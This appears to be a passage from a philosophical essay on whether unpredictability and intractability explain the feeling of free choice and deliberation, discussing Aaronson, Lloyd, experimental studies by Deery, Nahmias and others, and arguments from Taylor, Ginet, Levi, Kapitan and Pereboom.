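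Aaronson has suggested that photons of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, might carry freebits. A reader of his blog objected that this radiation comes from a hot, thoroughly mixed gas that physicists understand well, so it would hide any earlier freebits. Aaronson answered that physicists once said the same about radiation from black holes, but now have evidence that it may preserve information. He conceded that closer study of the early gas could rule out the cosmic background as the carrier. More exotic particles are a poor alternative, because any that interacted with brains often enough to matter should have shown up in experiments.

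Aaronson also considers two objections that his account has absurd consequences. The first is that the weather is chaotic too, and nobody thinks a thunderstorm is free. He replies that the odds of weather events can probably be calculated, even if the events themselves can't be predicted. For example, a supercomputer given the best measurements that physics allows might put the chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on some day next year at 23 per cent. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 per cent, which already averages over countless small disturbances. A brain may be different, because one neuron on the edge of firing might greatly change the odds of a decision, and the decision might change the rest of a life.

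In the second objection, a deterministic computer program converses as well as a human being. Sensors track a gerbil in a box across the room and send its movements to the program, which uses them to break ties. If the gerbil's movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, so are some of the program's decisions. The gerbil would thus seem to give the program a capacity for freedom, which the program would lose if someone unplugged the box.

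Aaronson is willing to ascribe Knightian unpredictability to a gerbil, but he treats it as necessary for free will, not sufficient, so adding the gerbil does not make the program free. The objection still has some force. If the program already weighs reasons and converses well, it is strange that a gerbil could supply something it needs for free will. One possible difference is that nobody knows how to separate a brain's noise from its thinking, but that concerns how the two are connected, not whether the noise has definite probabilities.

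Aaronson thinks a machine that could predict a person's choices in detail would come close to refuting free will. The example of the neighbour's shed counts against this, since correctly predicting the decision to help did not make it any less free. Aaronson is himself sceptical of the freebit account, and offers it partly for the questions it raises in neuroscience and cosmology.

### Testing what chance explains

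Freebits or ordinary quantum chance might be one reason the diner cannot foresee her order. To find out whether chance also helps explain why she feels free, we can separately vary whether anything before her order determines it and whether she can foresee it.

| | She cannot foresee her order | She can foresee her order |
|---|---|---|
| **Determined** | She hesitates, but the state of the world in 1900 had fixed the risotto. | She knows that her craving for risotto will win, and the state of the world in 1900 had fixed the craving. |
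| **Chancy** | She hesitates, and a quantum event settles it. | She knows that her craving for risotto will win, and a quantum event at breakfast had caused the craving. |

Suppose she is in the bottom left cell and someone replaces the chance events in her brain with the output of a pseudorandom program, as with Aaronson's robot. She is now in the top left cell. Her neurons fire with the same statistics as before, and she knows no more about what makes them fire. She would hesitate in the same way, and she would have no reason to answer differently if we asked whether both dishes had seemed open. So if she felt free before the change, she would feel just as free after it.

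The argument assumes that the feeling depends on how the brain operates and not on where its noise comes from. Someone could object that we directly sense that the future is open. But then the diner would have lost this sense without noticing, since she would think and say the same things about her choice. Balaguer has more reason than most to want such a sense, but he does not appeal to one. In the 2009 paper, he says that we know from experience that we make torn decisions, but that whether any of them are undetermined is an open question.

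Indeterminacy therefore does not help explain the feeling of choice. It might stop a particular person from foreseeing her decisions, but a deterministic process that she could not foresee would do the same. The right-hand column supports this, because a quantum event at breakfast does not make her order seem open at dinner.

The rows still differ in whether the future is open. In the top row, the past and the laws of nature allowed only the risotto, so the Consequence Argument applies to her order. In the bottom row, they also allowed something else, so the argument lacks its starting premise. But the diner cannot tell which row she is in from how it feels to choose.

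## Does unpredictability account for the feeling of choice?

Lloyd traces our impression of free will to the unpredictability of our decisions. If failing to foresee a choice fully explained this feeling, any act that people could not foresee would feel chosen, and people could not foresee any act that felt chosen. Both claims have counterexamples, though some are easier for a defender to answer than others.

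### Surprises that nobody feels they chose

People often surprise themselves without feeling that they chose anything. An eyelid twitches, a teacher calls a girl by her older sister's name, or someone wakes up gloomy on a day when nothing is wrong. People don't foresee these events, and they tend to disown them by saying they didn't mean to or don't know what came over them. A slip of the tongue feels less free than the sentence it interrupts, although the sentence was easier to predict.

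The defender can reply that the claim was always limited to decisions. The diner's order answers a question the diner was considering, but a twitch does not. On this version, people feel free when they cannot foresee where their own thinking will lead. Twitches, moods, most slips, the sneeze and the alien hand are then no longer counterexamples.

Mental arithmetic remains a counterexample to the claim that unpredictability accounts for the feeling of choice. Suppose someone asks the diner whether 221 is a prime number. She does not know whether she will say yes or no until she has tried a few divisors and found that 13 × 17 = 221. This is a decision in Lloyd's sense, but the answer never seems up to her.

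A defender could reply that the factors of 221 do not depend on what the diner thinks, while no order is correct until she decides on it. This seems right, and it resembles Ismael's point that a decision makes its own answer right. But it adds a condition unrelated to prediction. The diner feels that her order is up to her partly because her thinking settles it. Being unable to foresee the result may contribute to this feeling, but it is not enough to produce it.

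### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd turned his explanation into a test, modelled on Turing's proposal for testing whether a machine can think. Whoever or whatever takes it answers four questions about itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
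4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

According to Lloyd, anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that they have free will. Test-takers mark their own answers. A device built to print "yes, yes, yes, no" after any four questions would appear to pass, but Lloyd says we need not believe its answers.

A thermostat fails Lloyd's test for free will. It is a decider, because it takes in the temperature and decides whether to turn on the furnace, but it has only two internal states and cannot simulate anything. Lloyd remarks that it also cannot predict its own decisions, since it is too simple to do anything but behave. So even on his account, being unable to predict oneself is not enough to produce a belief in one's freedom, because the decider must also be able to model itself.

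Lloyd concludes that a phone's operating system seems to meet all the criteria for free will. It decides which programs run and how much memory each one gets, and it must count itself when it allocates memory. Given more memory whenever it needs it, it can also simulate any other computer. It has to run its algorithms to find out what they will decide. Lloyd writes an imaginary interview in which the system crashes when asked about its free will, after impatiently explaining how it works.

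But there is no evidence that a phone feels anything while it allocates memory. Lloyd agrees that a system can pass the test without being conscious, and a defender could add that the test concerns what a system believes about itself, which need not involve experience. This reply defends the test but makes it less useful to the illusion view, whose fourth step is about how the choice seems to the diner. If a phone can meet every condition in the explanation without experiencing anything, the explanation leaves out whatever makes the choice seem open to her. There is also no evidence about the phone's beliefs, since Lloyd had to invent its side of the conversation.

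Another problem with the test, which does not depend on machines, is that it classifies deciders rather than particular choices. The diner would give the same four answers while choosing her dinner, sneezing or looking for the factors of 221. Her feeling of choice comes and goes during the evening, and facts about her that stay the same cannot explain why. Even the fourth question is about her decisions in general, and Lloyd's theorems allow her to foresee many of them.

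### Choices people can see coming

Lloyd's lunch orders felt free to him even though his wife always knew what he would choose. A defender of the unpredictability account can easily reply that only the chooser's own ignorance matters. Lloyd himself says that a decision remains open to the person making it even if a neuroscientist has correctly predicted it from that person's brain signals.

However, Lloyd had been at every one of those lunches, so he could have predicted his order as his wife did, by remembering what he had last time. The difficulty of computing his choice therefore cannot be what made it seem open to him. The defender has to say that Lloyd didn't think back to past lunches because, while he read the menu, he was asking himself which dish he would enjoy, not which he would probably order. This may well be true, but it explains the feeling of choice by his inattention to something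 he could easily work out, rather than by the unpredictability that his theorems describe.

In other cases, the chooser does seem to know beforehand what they will choose. Deery, Bedke and Nichols discuss Martin Luther in *Phenomenal Abilities* (2013). Luther had to renounce his writings or become an outlaw. According to legend, he prayed and took advice for a day and then said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." He probably knew beforehand what he would say, and he certainly regarded the refusal as his own act. Deery and colleagues suggest that he was expressing his commitment, and that he may still have thought it was up to him whether to give in.

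A defender of the illusion view can take Luther more literally. If he foresaw his refusal and felt that he could do nothing else, then he lost the sense of having alternatives when he knew what he would do, as the illusion view predicts. He still felt that the refusal came from him, which the defender can attribute to Luther's ignorance of its causes.

Another reply is that anyone who foresees a choice has already made it. If the diner settles on the risotto during the bus ride, she has the feeling of choice then and only announces her decision at the table. This describes many habitual choices well, but if the defender gives the same answer in every case, no evidence could count against the claim. Whenever someone foresaw a choice and still felt that it was open, the defender would say that she had already decided or that her foresight was incomplete. To test the claim, we need a way to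 tell whether a person is still deciding without relying on whether she can foresee the result.

An experiment by Deery and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. They gave people 50 cents to donate to either a charity for an endangered tree or one for children with cancer. Before choosing, 43 of 50 participants agreed that it felt as though they could choose either. Of the 40 whose answers the researchers analysed further, 90 per cent gave the money to the children's charity. When the choice was between two tree charities, and so presumably harder to predict, 39 of 42 agreed. The difference between 86 and 93 per cent is too small to mean much with groups of this size. So a choice that most participants could probably have predicted felt about as open as a less predictable one. However, the researchers did not ask participants whether they already knew what they would choose.

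Easy choices matter because they are so common. Some philosophers hold that people exercise free will only when they are torn, for instance between duty and desire, and Peter van Inwagen accepts that people would then rarely exercise it. Nahmias disagrees. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono, 2026), a survey of research on what deciding feels like, describes his example of a confident agent, who has no doubt about which option to take and has just as much control over her actions. If Nahmias is right, people exercise free will in many choices that they could have foreseen.

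### What people mean by "I could have chosen otherwise"

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own experience to describe the feeling of choice, and they disagree. John Searle says we sense that we could be doing something else right now with all other conditions the same. John Stuart Mill held that a man who decides against murder is conscious that he could have committed it only if he had wanted to kill more strongly than he recoiled from killing. In a deterministic world, the feeling Searle describes would be mistaken, but the one Mill describes could be accurate.

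In 2004, Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 undergraduates who had never studied the philosophy of free will to imagine, or preferably remember, a tough decision after which they thought, "I could have chosen otherwise." The students then picked the statement that best described what they had in mind. The first was that they could have chosen otherwise "even if everything at the moment of choice had been exactly the same". The second was that they could have done so "only if something had been different", such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. About two thirds chose the second statement, which is compatible with determinism, about a third chose the first, and a few chose neither.

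Deery and colleagues have several objections to this. The students were told to think that they could have chosen otherwise, so they may not have felt this when they made the decisions they remembered. They were also looking back at a choice instead of making one. When the decision was tough, they may have answered as Luther did, using "I could not have done otherwise" to express how firmly they held a view. Finally, some students may not have understood what it would mean for everything to be exactly the same.

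Deery and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid these problems. Participants, recruited online, first faced a choice and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it felt as though they could take either option. Those who answered 5 or more then learned about determinism under the name "causal completeness". They read, for example, that if we replayed the past up to the moment when Barack Obama picked Joe Biden as his running mate, with Obama thinking all the same thoughts, he would pick Biden again. They had to answer true-or-false questions about this, with a correction and a second attempt after a wrong answer. The remaining participants rated their agreement that if causal completeness is true, "I couldn't really have chosen differently than I did".

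Study 2 used the charities. In Study 3, participants were offered two buttons, one of which would earn them five cents, but were not told which. Half rated whether they felt that they could choose either button, then answered the question about determinism as before. The other half rated whether they felt that they did not know which was the bonus button, then rated whether causal completeness would mean that they had known all along.

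| What participants rated | People who reached the last question | Average agreement that determinism conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling able to choose either of two tree charities (imagined choice) | 35 | 5.60 |
| Feeling able to choose either of two tree charities (real choice) | 37 | 5.78 |
| Feeling able to choose the tree or the cancer charity (real choice) | 40 | 5.85 |
| Feeling able to choose either button | 41 | 5.34 |
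| Not knowing which button earned the bonus | 38 | 2.66 |

All five averages clearly differ from the midpoint of 4. People thought that determinism would make their sense of having options mistaken but would leave their ignorance unchanged. Deery and colleagues infer that feeling able to choose either option is not merely feeling uncertain.

These studies do not fully explain why Nahmias's students answered differently. In an earlier experiment, Deery and colleagues asked people to imagine steering a sled left or right at a fork, either now or many years ago. They expected people who imagined the past choice to give fewer answers that conflict with determinism, but found no significant difference (4.93 for the present and 5.24 for the past). Looking back is therefore unlikely to have made the students' answers compatible with determinism.

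### Three limits of the studies

One of three limits that Honma and colleagues find in the later experiments is that participants had to recall the feeling after hearing about determinism, which may have changed how they described it. The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks this would happen because merely asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism raises the standard for calling anything free, so people judge an experience to conflict with determinism when it doesn't.

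Second, people could pass the two true-or-false questions without understanding determinism. With two attempts at each question, someone who always guessed would have a three in four chance of passing each one and would pass both more than half the time. However, only about 6 per cent of participants failed, so at most about one in seven can have been guessing throughout. In two of the groups, the people who needed correcting were also less inclined than the rest to see a conflict with determinism. If confusion had produced the result, one would expect the opposite.

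Subtler misunderstandings are harder to rule out. Honma and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues in which people read about a deterministic world and passed a comprehension test of this sort. About 95 per cent then agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires would have no effect in such a world, and about as many agreed with one implying fatalism. People who think determinism makes their deliberation useless will naturally say that determinism conflicts with how deciding feels.

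The third limit matters most here because it concerns the comparison between openness and ignorance. Some compatibilists hold that an option feels open when it is epistemically open, meaning that nothing the chooser knows or believes rules it out. On this view, the relevant uncertainty is about which option she will choose. Participants in Study 3 instead rated their uncertainty about which button paid a bonus, which is a fact about the buttons and not about their own choice. A diner can be unsure whether the risotto contains celery but sure that she will order it.

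The researchers could correct the question by asking whether determinism would mean that participants had known which button they were going to press. Most people would probably say no, since a future can be fixed without being known. The numbers might then be similar, but the comparison would now concern the right kind of uncertainty.

Even so, it would not test the illusion view, because that view is about what causes the feeling, and these questions are about what the feeling implies. In the arrowhead illusion, the arrowheads cause people to see a difference in length. In the same way, not knowing what she will order might cause the diner to feel that the future itself is open. She could then correctly say that determinism is compatible with her ignorance but not with how things feel, which is the pattern in the table. The results count against the compatibilist claim that the feeling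 is only an awareness of one's own uncertainty, but not against the claim that uncertainty produces the feeling.

### Rival explanations of felt openness

The philosophers Deery and Nahmias, who had each co-written one of these studies, later reviewed the evidence together in *The Experience of Free Agency* (2023). They write that it "appears to cut both ways", and they discuss two explanations for why some people report a feeling that conflicts with determinism. Both explanations bear on the illusion view.

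Horgan distinguishes between not experiencing an act as determined by earlier states and experiencing it as *not* determined by them. He thinks that introspection can establish the first but not the second, and that people mistake the first for the second. Someone in a silent room does not hear a mosquito, but this is not the same as hearing that there is none. If Horgan is right, ignorance of causes is involved in the feeling of choice, much as Spinoza thought, but it leads people to misdescribe their experience, which itself contains no error.

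Deery explains the feeling of choice by how people plan, not by their ignorance. To plan, people imagine what would follow from each thing they might do. The diner pictures herself with the fish, then with the risotto, and compares the two evenings. To do this, she has to treat her choice as something she can set either way and ignore whatever will in fact cause it, just as an engineer testing a valve turns it both ways without asking why it was in its present position. If someone later asks her to think of her order as the result of everything that came before it, she has to picture only one possible order. The two pictures seem to conflict, so she concludes that the feeling is inconsistent with determinism. According to Deery, they are only two ways of representing the same choice, each useful for its own purpose.

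This account plausibly explains the restaurant case. Lloyd was comparing dishes, so each seemed open to him, and his past orders were not part of the comparison. It also explains why the factors of 221 do not seem up to the diner, since she is not picturing the consequences of making 221 prime. It explains Luther's case less well, because he must have compared the consequences of renouncing and refusing, yet he said that only one option was open to him. Horgan and Deery can accept that people usually cannot foresee their choices, but their explanations imply that the feeling of choice could persist even if people could foresee them.

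### Whether less predictable means freer

The surveys so far asked people to describe a feeling, but other psychologists have looked more directly for a connection between unpredictability and freedom. *People believe they have more free will than others* (Pronin and Kugler, 2010) reports four experiments. In the first, according to Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010), fifty college students rated from 1 to 7 how predictable events were in their own lives or in a roommate's, and they judged their own pasts and futures to be less predictable. In the second and third, people thought that more paths were possible in their own futures than in their peers'. In the fourth, they saw their own behaviour as driven more by intentions and desires.

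This is roughly what we would expect if the illusion view were right, but the effect is smaller than it first appeared. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment three times, with questions about choices such as a university subject, a career and a spouse. The original experiment found a gap between self and other of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The gap in the pooled replications was about a third of that size.

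| Sample | How predictable one's own life is | How predictable the other person's life is |
|---|---|---|
| 47 students in Hong Kong | 3.63 | 4.34 |
| 126 American students | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| 424 students, each rating one person | 3.27 | 3.58 |
| 434 students, each rating both | 3.44 | 3.44 |

In the last row, where the same people rated themselves and someone else, the gap disappeared. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that people correct the bias once they can compare the two answers. If so, the belief that one is less predictable than others is not very firm, and it seems unlikely to be the basis of a feeling that returns whenever one has to choose. The illusion view does not strictly need this belief, though. On that view, the diner cannot foresee her order, and she might think the same of everybody else.

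It is also unclear whether the ratings measure freedom. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that the usual questionnaires on belief in free will do not directly mention unpredictability, and that Pronin and Kugler's method leaves open why people gave the ratings they did. In every replication, people rated the future as less predictable than the past, but anyone who knows the past and not the future would say this, whatever they think about free will. The events also unfold over years. Someone may be unable to predict whom she will marry because she does not know whom she will meet, which has little to do with how it feels to choose.

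Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, came closer to testing the cause of the feeling, because they varied the behaviour itself. In their first experiment, they prompted some people to perform a random sequence of actions and others a deterministic one. Those who performed the random sequence felt they had chosen their actions more freely. In the second, people watched animated figures and judged the ones that moved randomly to be choosing more freely, even when the randomness came largely from the figures' surroundings. This result supports Wolfram's remark that we start to speak of freedom when behaviour becomes complicated enough, but it is about how we see others.

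The first result is the best direct evidence for the illusion view, but it has two weaknesses. First, a random sequence is more varied as well as harder to foresee, and people may feel freer when they are not repeating themselves. They can notice variety in what they have already done, without trying to foresee their next action. Second, the result shows only that one way of acting felt freer than another. Both may have felt fairly free, or neither may have felt like much of a choice.

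### What an experiment would have to vary

None of these studies varied what the chooser could foresee while keeping her options and reasons the same. The brain-scanning experiments of Libet and Soon do not help, because nobody asked their volunteers whether the alternatives felt open.

A suitable experiment could give some participants the kind of knowledge Lloyd's wife had about his choices. People would choose repeatedly between the same two lunches over a month, and on the last day half of them would see a record of their own choices before ordering. Someone whose record shows risotto on eighteen days out of twenty would have good reason to expect to order it again, though the dishes are the same as before. To also test Deery's explanation, the researchers could ask half of each group to imagine eating each dish before ordering, and let the other half order as soon as they like.

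Just before ordering, each participant would rate how sure she is of what she will choose, how open both dishes seem to her, and how much the choice seems up to her. The last two need separate scales because Luther's case suggests that one can fall without the other. Nobody would mention determinism until participants had given their ratings.

| | Has seen her record | Has not seen her record |
|---|---|---|
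| **Imagines both meals** | Open if planning causes the feeling, less open if ignorance does | Open on either explanation |
| **Orders at once** | Not very open on either explanation | Open if ignorance causes the feeling, less open if planning does |

Only the top left and bottom right cells could separate the two explanations. If the record made people surer of their choice but both dishes still seemed just as open, ignorance of the outcome would not explain why a choice feels open. If ratings of openness fell as certainty rose, while people's sense that the choice was up to them stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the illusion view's claim that unpredictability explains why choices seem open.

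Some participants would order the fish to defy the record. The researchers could not exclude them, since they may be the ones to whom the choice felt most open. People who do not believe the record remain as ignorant of their choice as before, so the researchers would have to ask each person, after reading it, how sure they were of what they would order, and compare the ratings of openness at each level of certainty.

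## Does intractability explain deliberation?

On Lloyd's account, the diner finds out what she will order only by thinking it over. One might go further and claim that deliberating is simply running a computation whose result nobody could get any sooner. If so, intractability would explain deciding as well as the feeling that accompanies it.

Cryptographic hash functions are a counterexample to the claim that intractability explains deliberation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 cuts the text into blocks, scrambles each block in 64 rounds of simple arithmetic, and produces a 256-digit binary number. Changing one letter of the text changes about half of those digits. Any phone can run the function in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a shortcut for finding even the last digit.

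Suppose the diner types the menu and the date into her phone, runs the function, and orders the fish if the last digit is 0 and the risotto if it is 1. She cannot foresee her order, and no forecaster can work it out in fewer steps than the phone takes. But neither she nor the phone has deliberated, because nothing in the function's 64 rounds is a reason for or against ordering the fish.

Honma and colleagues describe deliberation as setting aside minor options, looking for reasons for and against the others, and trying to settle on one. New information affects deliberation and a hash differently. If the diner learns that the risotto contains shellfish, which makes her ill, she will switch to the fish. Adding "contains shellfish" to the text in the phone would also change the digits, but the new digits would be as likely to select the risotto as the fish. Deliberation works because it tends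 to move the choice toward the option that the information supports, however many steps it takes and whether or not anyone could skip them. Lloyd deliberated over the menu in Santa Fe for years even though his wife knew what he would order.

### Knowing what one will do

A defender of the illusion view could retreat to a weaker claim. Unpredictability may not turn a process into deliberation, but perhaps nobody can deliberate without it, since someone who already knows what she will do has nothing left to decide. In the 1960s the philosophers Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet built arguments against determinism on this thought. Lee, in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, sets out Taylor's version in four lines, which come to this:

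1. People can deliberate about what they will do.
2. If it is possible to know beforehand what they will do, they cannot deliberate about it.
3. If determinism is true, it is possible to know this beforehand.
4. So determinism is false.

Ginet argued that people cannot know their own decisions before making them, because to decide is to pass from uncertainty to a kind of knowledge. But if earlier causes produced a decision, the person could in principle work it out from those causes in advance. He concluded that earlier causes do not produce decisions.

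Line 2 is plausible only for what a person actually knows. The diner can deliberate as long as she does not know what she will order, even if her husband knows. Line 3 is also doubtful if it means that the person deciding could know her choice in advance, because determinism does not guarantee that she could learn of a forecast without making it false. Ginet's reasoning would also prove too much. Nobody can know a scientific discovery before making it, but that hardly shows that discoveries have no causes.

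Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, describes someone who deliberates despite already having a belief about what he will do. At ten in the morning Mr Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three, and asks his secretary to remind him. By 2:44 he has been so busy that he is no longer thinking about this, and he starts deliberating about whether to play golf or go bowling. A minute later the secretary reminds him and he readily agrees, which suggests that he never gave up his earlier decision. Kapitan concludes that a deliberator only has to assume he has not yet settled what he will do, and need not be ignorant of it.

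Taylor also argued that a deliberator must regard the choice as up to her, and that she cannot do so if she thinks conditions outside her control will produce it. On this view, a determinist who deliberates contradicts herself. Kapitan attributes much of the view's appeal to confusing not believing that something is so with believing that it is not so. While the diner is deliberating, she does not believe that anything has determined her to order the fish, but she need not believe that nothing has. If she is a determinist, she believes that something has already settled her order, but she has no belief about which dish it will be.

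### Betting on one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction" and took it further than Taylor or Ginet. He held that while the diner is deciding whether to order the risotto, she should not even think it 70 per cent likely that she will.

Levi's argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) uses bets, a standard way of measuring probabilities. If someone would pay at most $7 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. Suppose the diner prefers the risotto, and someone offers her a ticket worth $10 if she orders it. Levi holds that she should be willing to pay anything up to $10, because she can make sure of winning by ordering the dish she prefers anyway. By the usual measure, she is then certain that she will order the risotto. But Levi also holds that nobody can treat something as an option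 while being certain of not doing it, so the fish is no longer an option for her.

The same reasoning applies to every choice. The only options left would be those a rational person might take, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that people should assign such probabilities to their own options while deliberating.

Wolfgang Spohn, who defends a similar view, noticed another oddity in these bets. Suppose the diner now prefers the fish, by a margin worth $4 to her. If a ticket on the risotto costs $10 and pays $15, she should buy it and order the risotto, because the $5 gain outweighs her preference. If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6, she would gain only $2, so she should refuse it and have the fish. The odds are the same in both cases, so her answers cannot reveal a probability. Rabinowicz uses these figures to explain Spohn's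 argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, then disputes what follows from it.

Rabinowicz thinks the bets are at fault. Offering the diner a ticket gives her a new reason to order the risotto, which changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. To avoid this, he has the diner agree on a price for a $10 ticket without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the deal gives her no reason to favour either dish. Suppose she thinks she is 80 per cent likely to order the risotto. At a price of $6, she would expect to gain $2 as the buyer and lose $2 as the seller. If she wants to protect herself against the worse case, she will agree only to $8, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never completely ignorant of which side of a bet they will have to take. Still, the example shows that a person can assign a probability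 to her own choice without contradiction.

He also objects that the diner might doubt whether she would order the risotto after buying the ticket. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that buying the ticket and ordering the risotto is a single option under the diner's control, so there is no room for doubt. This is a fair defence of his example, but it assumes the certainty that the argument is meant to establish.

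Levi also says he never called probabilities for one's own options impossible. He thinks they are useless during deliberation, because the diner will choose the dish she likes best however likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz suggests they could save time. If she is very unlikely to order the tripe, she need not spend long thinking about it. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example in which the probabilities seem to come naturally. Someone is choosing between jobs at two universities when one raises its offer by $10,000. She has not decided, but she can reasonably think herself more likely to take that job than before.

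Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a more modest version of Levi's thesis. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident until lunchtime that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is 75 per cent confident now, because she has suspended that estimate until she finishes thinking. Liu and Price suggest that people are in a similar position about their own choices while they deliberate, and they accept that much of the dispute is about what to count as a probability. Their version is plausible, but it gives the illusion view little help. It explains why a forecast loses its authority while someone is deliberating, and this could happen even if the forecast had been easy to make.

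Hájek's answer to Levi identifies a more important kind of ignorance. The diner may be certain that she will choose the dish her reasons favour without knowing which dish that is. Working it out takes time, and until she has done so, both dishes are possible as far as she knows. If she could see at once what her reasons favoured, she would have nothing to deliberate about. Her limited ability to compute therefore helps to explain why she has to deliberate. But she needs to find out which dish is better, and a forecast of her order might not tell her that.

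In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) uses this gap to argue that someone can be certain of a choice and still have to make it. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust her judgement, so you are confident of it too. But you do not yet see the reasons as she expects you to, and you have not decided. As you slowly come to see the reasons for adopting, your trust in her forecast will grow.

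Levi's supporters could reply that you must set the forecast aside while you think. Hieronymi sees no need for this, because the forecast is that you will decide to adopt, and you still have to make that decision. Her example is convincing as long as you are willing to do what your friend expects. If you were set on proving your friend wrong, you could not rely on the forecast in the same way.

### The two doors

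Peter van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he does not know which is which. Van Inwagen asks us to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by, and it seems that the man cannot. Dana Nelkin adds that he can still deliberate about which handle to try.

The case is awkward for the view that deliberation requires only epistemic openness. Nothing the man believes rules out either door, so both are epistemically open to him. A determinist seems to be in a similar position. She believes that the past and the laws of nature have closed off all her options but one, and she does not know which one is left. If the man cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, it seems she cannot rationally deliberate about anything.

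In *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, Caruso (2020) offers himself as a counterexample, since he deliberated one morning about what to wear while believing that causes beyond his control determine everything he does. His example shows that determinists deliberate, which his opponents can accept. To show that determinists can do so without contradicting themselves, Caruso has to explain how his position differs from that of the man in the room.

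The explanation he adopts comes from Derk Pereboom, who, like Daniel Dennett and Kapitan, holds that deliberation requires options to be open only epistemically. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* groups Dennett and Kapitan together as holding that deliberation presupposes nothing more than this openness. But Kapitan does add a second condition, and so does Pereboom. For Kapitan, the diner regards the fish as open to her if she presumes two things:

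- **Contingency:** nothing she believes settles whether she will order the fish.
- **Efficacy:** she would order the fish if she chose to, and only if she chose to.

On Pereboom's account, to deliberate rationally, the diner must not be certain that she will order the fish or certain that she won't, and she must not believe that ordering it would conflict with anything she is treating as settled. She must also believe that if her deliberation led her to judge the fish best, then under normal conditions she would order it for that reason. The same requirements apply to the risotto. If Hieronymi is right, the ban on certainty is too strict, but her argument doesn't affect the condition about the efficacy of deliberation.

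The man in the room lacks efficacy, because if he judged it best to leave by the locked door, he would still be in the room. Kapitan describes a parallel case in which the person can deliberate. Nadia is in an ice cream shop. She dislikes chocolate, which gives her a rash, and she believes this will stop her from choosing it. That leaves 32 flavours. An astrologer has told her it is already determined that she will not choose a certain one of them, and she believes him. Like the man, she thinks one of her options is closed and cannot tell which. But if she did choose that flavour, the shop would serve it to her.

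| Question | Is every option epistemically open? | Would they do whatever they judged best? | Can they deliberate about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which door should the man leave by? | Yes | No | No |
| Which handle should he try? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should Nadia have chocolate? | No | Yes | No |
| Which of the 32 flavours should she have? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Taylor and van Inwagen would have to answer no in the last row, because Nadia does not believe that all 32 choices are really possible. That would mean she should leave without ice cream, which seems absurd. She is hungry, she likes some flavours better than others, and she will get a good one only by thinking about which to have. A determinist in a restaurant is in the same position. If the past has ruled out the fish, it has done so by leading her to choose something else, and the kitchen would still cook the fish if she ordered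 it.

*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that Pereboom has still not explained how the cases in which deliberating would be irrational differ from the ordinary case of a determinist. The problem appears when the obstacle is in the agent's mind instead of a locked door. Suppose the diner believes that a device in her brain will prevent her from judging one of the two dishes best, whatever its merits, but does not know which one. She would still order either dish if she judged it best, so she satisfies the efficacy condition. Yet comparing the dishes seems in some way futile.

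The condition must therefore also require that her judgement depend on the reasons she considers. An ordinary deterministic brain can satisfy this. The diner does not judge the fish best, because she had fish yesterday and wants a change. An incompatibilist will answer that the distant past fixed those reasons and how she would weigh them. That may count against her freedom, but it does not make the weighing pointless, because the reasons still affect the result.

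### Determinism and fatalism

Deliberation can still look pointless if its outcome is already fixed. *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024), a thesis that builds on Ismael's work, expresses the worry that nothing would be at stake when we weigh our options. Opponents of the Stoics made a similar point in the Idle Argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way, so there is no point in calling one. Chrysippus answered that your calling the doctor may be fated along with your recovery.

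His answer applies to determinism too. The earlier state of the world may guarantee that you recover, but only because it also guarantees that you call the doctor. Someone who says that you would recover whether or not you called has confused determinism with fatalism, as most people did in Nadelhoffer's experiments.

In a 1962 paper, Taylor defended a subtler fatalism that does not rely on causes preceding the choice. Applied to the diner, his argument starts from the claim that a risotto either will or won't arrive at her table tonight. Ordering the fish would ensure that no risotto arrives. So if a risotto will arrive, something necessary for her to order the fish is missing. Taylor assumes that nobody can do something when a necessary condition for it is missing, at that time or any other, so she cannot order the fish. By the same reasoning, if no risotto will arrive, she cannot order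 the risotto. Either way, one of the two orders is already beyond her power.

Taylor's assumption is reasonable for conditions that must be in place before she acts, such as the waiter being there to take her order. But the absence of a risotto would result from her ordering the fish, so Taylor is wrong to treat it as something she needs before she can order.

Ginet argued in 1966 that determinism makes our choices ineffective, and that a person who believed this could not choose without being aware of a constant delusion. Kapitan replies that the argument depends on what "ineffective" means. If an ineffective choice is one that plays no essential part in determining what the person does, determinism does not imply that our choices are ineffective. If it is simply a choice determined by earlier causes, Ginet still has to show that a deliberator must believe her choice is undetermined.

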